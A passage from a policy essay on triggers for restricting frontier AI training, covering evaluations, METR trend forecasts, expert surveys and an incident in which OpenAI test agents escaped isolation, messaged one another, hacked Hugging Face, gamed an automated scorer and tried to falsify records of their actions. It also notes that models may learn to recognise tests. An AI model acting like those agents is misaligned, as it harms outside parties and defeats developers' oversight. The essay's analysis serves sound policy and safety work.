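This probability is below the 4% at which restriction became worthwhile in the earlier example, so the government should allow the model. If models learn to recognise the test and it catches only half of the dangerous ones, a pass leaves the probability at about 5.8%, and the government should restrict the model even though it passed. A rule that depends on the test then amounts to a ban, because models are restricted whether they pass or fail.

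The evaluators' independence is also limited, more by their need for access than by payment. METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release under an unpaid agreement. It had ten working days of access for its capability tests, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR did not aim to verify that the model complied with the thresholds in Anthropic's policies. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's legal and communications team had to approve what METR published. METR also reports that several large developers have given it access to models and tokens for its research. An evaluator that relies on such access may hesitate to offend a company whose next model it wants to test.

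Amodei's proposal would make testing compulsory, so companies could no longer turn evaluators away. The evaluators could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The essay leaves open who would choose and pay the private evaluators. If developers chose and paid them, an evaluator with a reputation for strictness might lose customers.

Alaga and Schuett add the more practical concern that a developer might release a different model from the one it submitted. OpenAI released a different version of GPT-4 from the one outside evaluators had examined. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the auditor compare the submitted and released models' outputs on a secret set of questions, or that compute providers check that a digital fingerprint of the weights still matches. Any later fine-tuning would change the fingerprint, so the regulator would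 also need a rule for which changes require a new test.

### From one model's results to the next model's training

These tests all need a trained model, so a government that wants to limit the next training run has to extrapolate, and METR's trend is one way to do that. If the best public models have a horizon of 27 hours now, then in six months the horizon should be about 86 hours at the recent rate, or about 49 at the older, slower one. Few other forecasts in this field have as much data behind them, but this one is for the best models in general, and a particular run may do much better or worse. A trigger that relied on the trend would give a false alarm if progress stalled, and would miss a jump of the kind Mowshowitz worries about.

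A government could reduce the uncertainty by testing the new model at intervals during training and stopping the run if it reached the pass mark. This would replace a long extrapolation with several short ones. But it would be weaker than a licence, because every run could start, and it would miss abilities that appear only after post-training.

A trigger for limiting training needs evidence about the developer's security as well as a good forecast of the next model's abilities. If Mythos Preview's successor will be better at finding and exploiting flaws in software, that is a reason to control who may use it. It is a reason not to train the successor only if control is likely to fail, for example because a foreign government could steal the weights or because the model might escape its developer's supervision. A rule could use both kinds of evidence by barring a developer from training a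 more capable model until it had shown that it could protect the last one. This would resemble SB 1047's security conditions, except that a test result would decide when they applied.

The evidence is most relevant to the next model when the ability in question is AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. This matters for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones with progressively less human work. A government worried about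 that process could not wait to see its results before acting, because each new model would help produce the next.

The measurement is still too rough for a sharp limit. A trigger set at double the earlier rate would fall in the middle of METR's interval, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the material METR had found most informative from the public version, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers largely have to trust them.

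METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was a much more promising way to judge the risk of misaligned AI than examining one model at its public release. Such assessments would also suit a limit on training, because a regulator could schedule one before a large run. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence could read what Anthropic withheld from the public without sharing it with Anthropic's competitors.

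## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and harm as evidence

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a capability test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The attack did little lasting damage, and people who accept the same facts disagree about what the attack implies for more capable models.

### What happened

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own, with reduced safeguards to see their full ability. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents exploited security flaws in the company's research systems, found a way to exchange messages, reached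 the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had been after the test's answers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. They expected the scorer to check how they had got the answers, but OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

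About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. A few refused to take part, according to OpenAI. Many looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer.

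Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. The agents also used four accounts on other services, and by 19 July they had gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

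OpenAI did not know about the breach for about a week, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

### What the investigations left open

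Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Because of the volume, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that model, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them.

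OpenAI set the period the investigators examined, agreed on the questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. A government deciding whether to limit training would want answers to all three questions.

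OpenAI reports that unauthorised communication between agents, and attempts to probe the systems around them, became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal research model behind most of the attack. The training also rewarded some of the cheating. So the cause lay partly in the training, not only in the test. But the evidence does not point to any particular amount of compute. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, so a compute threshold would probably have treated the two alike.

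Other developers have disclosed less severe cases. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered outside systems, and one case at Meta. In September *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies in which agents defied their developers' intentions.

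### Amodei's argument from similar misalignment

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives the incident as one of two reasons to slow the development of AI capabilities, the other being that AI has begun to speed up its own development. He accepts that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worries that a group of agents with greater abilities and similar misalignment (pursuit of goals their developer did not intend) could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the potential damage would keep growing after that.

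The argument depends on capability rising faster than misalignment falls. Rapid growth in capability is well supported. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about threefold in 6 months and tenfold in 12, although no one has shown how a longer time horizon translates into damage. It is much less certain that misalignment will fall more slowly, because developers are now training specifically against the behaviour seen in July.

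Whether a restriction on training is worth its cost also depends on his figure for the damage. If the hijacked network caused $300 billion in damage and a restriction would avert half of that, the restriction would be worth at most $150 billion, even if the harm were certain. The restriction in the earlier example cost $200 billion, so the case for one that expensive rests on the larger damage Amodei expects later.

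He asks for something milder. By pacing, he means giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, not halting training. His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, much as some banks have government supervisors on site. The evaluators would report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where there are legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

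Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense when it was first proposed in 2023, because models then could not act coherently enough for researchers to learn much about their misalignment. Current models can, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. On this view, incidents like the one in July both reveal a danger and make the extra time more useful.

### The case for an ordinary security failure

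Several critics blamed OpenAI rather than its models. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that switching off safeguards is a human decision. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI "completely reckless" for weakening the models' guardrails, isolating the models badly and failing to watch them. He also thought the company was using the incident as publicity. A commentary in Lawfare also criticized OpenAI's account for not describing the event as negligence.

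OpenAI's own findings give these critics a good deal of support. OpenAI was not running its monitors for agents' reasoning on the test, and it estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In later trials, the instructions and software that surround its public models cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. An internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier.

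If this is the whole explanation, the remedy is better security and monitoring, which would cost far less than a limit on training. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists most of the same mitigating factors but does not treat them as reassuring. The agents were trying to pass a test, but researchers have long used "misalignment" to mean a model pursuing its assigned goal by means nobody intended.

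The two readings are compatible, since the models had a dangerous tendency and OpenAI failed to apply safeguards that would probably have contained it. The readings lead to different policies only if safeguards will stop working on more capable models, and a 100-fold reduction measured on today's models does not settle that. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are almost inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, so an accident that is normal in this sense can still be hard to prevent next time.

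### How far an incident should move an estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much a new event should change a probability. Let p be the probability of the danger before the event, and k how many times as likely the event is if the danger is real as it is if the danger is not. The new probability is

p′ = (p × k) / (p × k + 1 − p)

Take an invented example in which a government thinks there is a 2% chance that unrestricted training will lead to a catastrophe. An incident then occurs that is four times as likely if this danger is real, say 40% instead of 10%. The new estimate is

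(0.02 × 4) / (0.02 × 4 + 0.98) ≈ 7.5%

Under the earlier decision rule, restriction became worthwhile at 4%, so this incident would change the decision. A factor of 2 would raise the estimate only to 3.9%, just below the threshold, and a factor of 10 would raise it to about 17%.

People who disagree about July's incident mostly disagree about the size of this factor. Those who blame the set-up will say that any company that gives thousands of unmonitored hacking agents impossible tasks should expect a break-in, whether or not later models will be catastrophic. On that view, the factor is close to 1 and the estimate should barely change. Those who agree with Amodei may concede that a break-in was likely either way, but find it much harder to explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack they recognised as wrong if such models are basically controllable. New evidence could narrow the disagreement.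 The factor would rise if models from several developers behaved the same way with achievable tasks and normal safeguards, and fall if the behaviour disappeared after modest changes to training.

Later incidents should usually count for less than the first. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train their models in similar ways and used similar tests, and some probably searched their records because of what had happened at OpenAI. Because the cases share these causes, once a government knows about the first, the others are not very surprising on either view. A government that applied a factor of 4 separately to each case would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 and mistakenly raise its estimate from 2% to 84%.

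### What developers choose to disclose

The calculation assumes that the public hears about incidents regardless of what they show. If developers instead published only 20% of incidents when the danger is real, because those look worst, and 80% when it is not, the chance of a published incident would be 8% in both cases (0.4 × 0.2 and 0.1 × 0.8). The factor would fall from 4 to 1, so a published incident would not be evidence for or against the danger.

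A period with no reported incidents also becomes less reassuring. If every incident became public, such a period would lower the 2% estimate to about 1.3%. If only a quarter became public, regardless of what they showed, the estimate would fall only to about 1.8%.

The July attack was hard to conceal because Hugging Face had detected it and called in law enforcement before OpenAI knew about it. Many other incidents would be easier to hide, and Astral Codex Ten asks how many had already gone unreported. Hutchins's suspicion raises the opposite concern, that a company that gains attention from frightening stories about its models may publish too many of them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a list the company has updated since July, calls the Hugging Face attack the most severe it has identified. Such a list is useful, but it covers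 only what the developer found and chose to include. A legal duty to report, with the same criteria for every company, would make the number of reported incidents much easier to interpret.

### What an incident trigger must define

An incident trigger would restrict training after a specified kind of event. Its drafters would first have to decide how severe the event must be. Harm is the easiest measure to apply, but July's attack would not have set off a trigger based on it. A trigger based on loss of control would have gone off early.

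| Possible trigger | Would events at OpenAI have met it? |
|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (the scale in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk) | No |
| Unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems | Yes, by 9 July |
| Agents reaching the internet against the developer's restrictions | Yes, by 26 May |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* sets out graded warning levels for loss of control, from normal operation to a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms that control a system. A law could attach a different measure to each level. Its drafters would have to decide whether incidents during tests count. A shutdown bill introduced in Congress in July would require reports only of events outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, so it would have excluded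 the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI already had its own trigger. Platformer points out that the company had promised in its safety policy to halt further development if a model reached "critical" ability, which includes exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. Platformer thought the attack seemed to qualify, and OpenAI did not respond when asked. One could dispute whether Hugging Face was critical or well defended, and how many systems count as "many". OpenAI did pause some training on its latest models, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. But the company chose to pause after the incident, and no regulator could have enforced that decision.

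Near misses are events that could have caused harm but did not. The agents' first known access to the internet came more than six weeks before they took control of Hugging Face's servers, so a rule that covered near misses could have brought in investigators in time. But near misses are common, so a rule that stopped training after each one might stop it almost permanently. It would also give developers a strong reason not to look for them. A better rule would probably require an investigation after a near miss, reserve restrictions for more serious events, and punish concealing an incident more heavily than the incident itself.

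The investigators need powers that Wijk and colleagues did not have. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. If an investigation's findings could stop a training run, the developer should not choose the period it covers, the questions or the redactions. The rule must also state whom it restricts. OpenAI's failure to monitor a test is a reason to restrict OpenAI, but a tendency that arises from training methods used across the industry may be a reason to restrict all developers.

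If a reporting deadline ran from discovery, the developer with the weakest monitoring would get the most time to report. In the Hugging Face case, the deadline would have started running more than a week after the attack. *Information Age* reported that the Australian government learned only in September of an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare data portal in June. A rule could instead start the deadline at the incident and excuse a late report only if the developer's monitoring had met a set standard.

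Investigations also take time. The two main reports on July's attack appeared 36 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, and they left important questions open. A government could impose a short automatic pause during the investigation and require stronger findings to extend it. OpenAI now does something similar on a small scale. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

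### The pause on gain-of-function research

The US government has restricted research after accidents before. In mid-2014 it disclosed that a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention might have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, and that another had sent out a flu sample contaminated with the dangerous H5N1 strain. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). No one is known to have fallen ill.

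That October the White House paused new federal funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. These experiments had been controversial since 2011, but none of the accidents had involved them. The accidents were evidence that good laboratories make serious mistakes, not that a modified virus would cause a pandemic. July's incident likewise revealed more about how containment fails than about how much a stronger model could destroy.

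The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. A contractor assessed the risks and benefits, an advisory board made recommendations in 2016, and the NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. After that, a panel of officials would review the riskiest proposals before the government funded them. The government had replaced a general stop with case-by-case approval, without finding that the research was safe. The equivalent for AI would be replacing a ban on large training runs with a licence requirement for each one.

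This took just over three years. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, frontier training compute would increase more than a hundredfold in that time, so AI developers would lose far more progress in a pause of the same length, and foreign rivals could use the pause to catch up. The government was also able to stop much of the virus research by withholding its own money, an option it lacks with AI because companies pay for their own training runs.

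### The White House Accord

The main US response to the incidents was voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Internal controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and after release, and should keep it from hacking into systems. A separate internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again, and an independent board committee should oversee the results.

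The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open turning the measures into law later. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", according to Basu. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

The outside checks resemble the first step of Amodei's plan, and they might have exposed the missing monitors at OpenAI. But none of the four layers limits training compute or requires permission for a training run. An auditor who found that a company's controls had failed would report to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem, but the company could keep training its next model in the meantime.

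## Expert statements and surveys as measures of consensus

People who agreed on the facts of July's attack still disagreed about what it implied for stronger models. A government that cannot settle such a question itself may ask what most experts think. Experts have given their views in open statements, which only people who agree will sign, and in surveys, which can also reach people who disagree.

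### Three statements

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". By early May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The major developers did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

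The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The statement launched on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) reports that the first signatories included Bengio, Russell, five Nobel laureates, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and several evangelical leaders.

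*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The signatories are employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

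| | Pause letter (2023) | Superintelligence statement (2025) | *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 27,565 by May 2023 | 71,390, including 5,000 from another group's petition | 1,171 |
| Who signed | Researchers, executives and the public | Researchers, public figures and the public | Employees of frontier companies |
| Demand | Pause training above GPT-4's level | Prohibit superintelligence | US support for developing tools to pace AI |
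| When the limit ends | After at least six months, with safety protocols in place | After consensus on safety and public buy-in | No limit requested |

The employees asked for much less than the signatories of the other two statements. Leaders of rival companies signed the employees' statement, so it is probably the best evidence of agreement among people who know the newest models. But the signatories agreed only that a way to slow down should exist, and their comments differ considerably. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, while Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

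A count of signatures also doesn't show what share of a field agrees with a statement. A government can infer from the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* that at least 1,171 people agree with it, but nobody knows how many employees read it and declined to sign.

More signatures may not sway governments, because they would not answer the objections that the United States and China have raised. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, an article that shares the statement's title, reports that in September, after Amodei and other chief executives called for a slowdown, President Trump objected that it would let China catch up, and China's foreign ministry called the warnings "fearmongering".

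### Consensus on danger or consensus on safety

Governments that restrict a technology on scientific advice usually wait until experts agree that it is dangerous. The 2025 statement instead calls for a prohibition first, to be lifted only after experts agree that development is safe. Russell described it as not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

Suppose that on a panel of 30 experts, 12 think training the next generation of models would be dangerous, 12 think it would be safe, and 6 are unsure. The law counts two-thirds of the panel, or 20 members, as a consensus. Neither view has enough support, so the training goes ahead if the government needs a consensus on danger to restrict it, but not if developers need a consensus on safety before they can start.

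When experts are divided, then, the outcome depends on the default rather than the evidence. Eleven sceptics can block a restriction under the usual rule for as long as they remain unconvinced, and eleven worried members can block training under the reversed rule for just as long.

Developers who can train until others prove danger have a reason not to look for it, a problem Casper and colleagues described in the dispute over SB 1047. Reversing the burden of proof, so that developers need a consensus on safety before they train, gives them a reason to pay for safety research and publish it.

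The weakness of the reversed rule is that nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, so evidence of safety would have to come from theory and weaker models. If a third of experts believed that such evidence could never be enough, the prohibition would be permanent, whatever the intent. The statement also does not specify how broad the consensus must be or who would declare it.

Public buy-in is easier to measure. Hardin cites a US poll, released by the institute itself, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten US adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Neither result shows what the public would give up for a limit on training.

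*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a reason not to wait for consensus. It cites surveys in which many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and points out that nuclear power regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely. This argument fits a decision rule that multiplies probability by loss, under which experts need to agree only that the danger is not negligible. But it still depends on how many experts the surveys show hold that view, and on how reliable their answers are.

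### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey is the one Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Fifty-eight percent of respondents gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%.

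Respondents also chose the pace of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic: 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. A government could cite the survey to support a limit, because most respondents saw at least a 1-in-20 chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, or to oppose one, because only about a third preferred slower progress.

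O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise this survey for treating researchers as if they could foresee the future, and note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. In their own mid-2024 survey, they asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 researchers in their sample, about 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

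These findings are compatible with those of Grace and colleagues. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about criminals using AI next year. Only 3% named existential risk as their top concern in 2024, but the other 97% did not necessarily consider it negligible.

Both surveys predate the current models. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The increase from 35% in 2023 may reflect a large shift in opinion, which the events of 2026 would help to explain, but asking different people different questions can also produce a gap of that size.

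### Who answers and what they are asked

Most researchers who receive a survey ignore it. About 15% of those contacted took part in the 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which includes people who started the questionnaire without finishing it, and the answers they analysed came from only 4.3% of those invited. This matters if worried researchers are more likely to reply. Suppose a third of all researchers want a slowdown, and they are twice as likely to answer as the rest. Their share of the answers is then

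(1/3 × 2) / (1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1) = 50%

Grace and colleagues paid participants, kept hints about the topic out of the invitation, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so activists probably did not dominate the sample. This is reassuring, but the views of the 85% who did not respond remain unknown. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows an extreme case of self-selection. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of about 50% to nearly the same extinction question, compared with 5% among the surveyed researchers.

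The wording of a question can affect survey results as much as the choice of respondents. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is a set of tasks. When Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of a milestone by a fixed year, the answers implied dates about twice as far away as when they asked for the year that matched a fixed probability. They also cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events.

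The choice of experts can also decide the result. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues describe, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. Only the AI experts' median would have met a trigger set at 1%. Some of the gap may reflect how the organisers found their experts. About 42% of the experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

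Researchers at frontier companies have seen the newest models but earn their living from them. University researchers, who made up most of O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, have less at stake, but they usually have less access to those models. Neither group has special knowledge of how well a foreign government would comply with a limit, or what the limit would cost.

### What a median can hide

To return to the panel of 30, suppose its members put numbers on their views. The twelve who think training is safe give a 1% chance of catastrophe, the six who are unsure give 5%, and the twelve who think it is dangerous give 20%. The median is 5%, a figure that only six members believe. The mean is

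(12 × 1% + 6 × 5% + 12 × 20%) / 30 = 9.4%

A government that trusts all 30 equally and wants to compare expected losses should use the mean. The gap between the mean and the median is just as large in real surveys. On one of the direct questions about extinction in 2023, the median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A few people who write 50% when they have no idea can also raise the mean considerably. The full spread of answers is more useful than either number because it shows whether the experts agree. A panel split between 1% and 20% has a disagreement that research might resolve, whereas one in which everyone says 5% needs no further argument.

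### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel, known as LEAP, that surveys the same people repeatedly, because a one-off survey cannot show whether its respondents predict well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on the panel, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison.

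In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered once on the assumption that AI would still be only a capable assistant in 2030, and once on the assumption that it would match or surpass the best humans. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians:

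| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasts of this kind are more useful to a government than a single probability of doom. The table suggests that a limit on training that turned rapid progress into slow progress might lower the risk this century by about eight percentage points. This is a rough upper estimate, because a limit might slow progress only a little, and a world in which progress is slow for technical reasons may differ from one in which governments have slowed it. The same panel expects rapid progress to bring large benefits, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. An unnecessary limit would delay or prevent those benefits.

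The experts also gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models. A law that used expert forecasts would need equally exact definitions, and similar events would fall just outside them.

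*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported more alarming numbers from a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. According to MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The LEAP experts put the chance that the catastrophe they were asked about would happen by 2030 at 1% or less. Most of the gap presumably comes from the word "catastrophic", because an event can be catastrophic without killing 800 million people. A newspaper could still report both results as expert opinion on AI catastrophe.

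The panels' forecasts so far suggest that experts tend to underestimate AI progress. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, but by July 2026 one signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* was writing of AI's "frontier math breakthroughs". These underestimates do not prove that experts also underestimate danger, but they are a reason not to treat median forecasts as cautious upper limits.

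Even professional forecasters can misread their own questions. The first LEAP report presented 23% as the chance experts gave to rapid progress by 2030, when it was their forecast of the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers noticed the error, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

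### Bodies that assess evidence together

Surveys collect opinions that people formed separately, whereas an assessment body has experts read the same evidence and argue about it. The leading example for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition was written by Bengio and colleagues. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers for the first edition. The report mainly summarises evidence. It notes where experts already agree but has no procedure for bringing them to agreement.

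In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members are to publish a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) wrote that the panel's function was still unclear and that its role was possibly in jeopardy after President Trump's remarks at the UN that September. He would prefer that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, lead the work of forming a consensus. NeurIPS could start with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after.

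His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau chooses among them for expertise and balance. The chosen scientists try to reach a reasoned agreement through discussion, without voting. If they can't, they describe the disagreement in standard terms tied to ranges of probability. Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto a change that misstates the science.

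Bommasani acknowledges that, to reach agreement, the IPCC tends to concentrate on expected outcomes it can quantify and may play down extreme ones. Experts disagree most about AI's extreme risks, so a similar process would probably work worst for the dangers that could justify a limit on training. His examples of questions to agree on are narrower, such as which capability evaluations are reliable and what a regulatory threshold should measure. Agreement on those questions would still help, because it would settle whether a test result or a compute figure could serve as a trigger.

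NeurIPS also depends heavily on funding from AI companies. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for peer review could manage this, but a panel whose findings might stop a billion-dollar training run would face much more pressure than a reviewer.

### The ozone layer

Governments have restricted an industry before scientists were certain. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, in a cycle:

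Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the cycle unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

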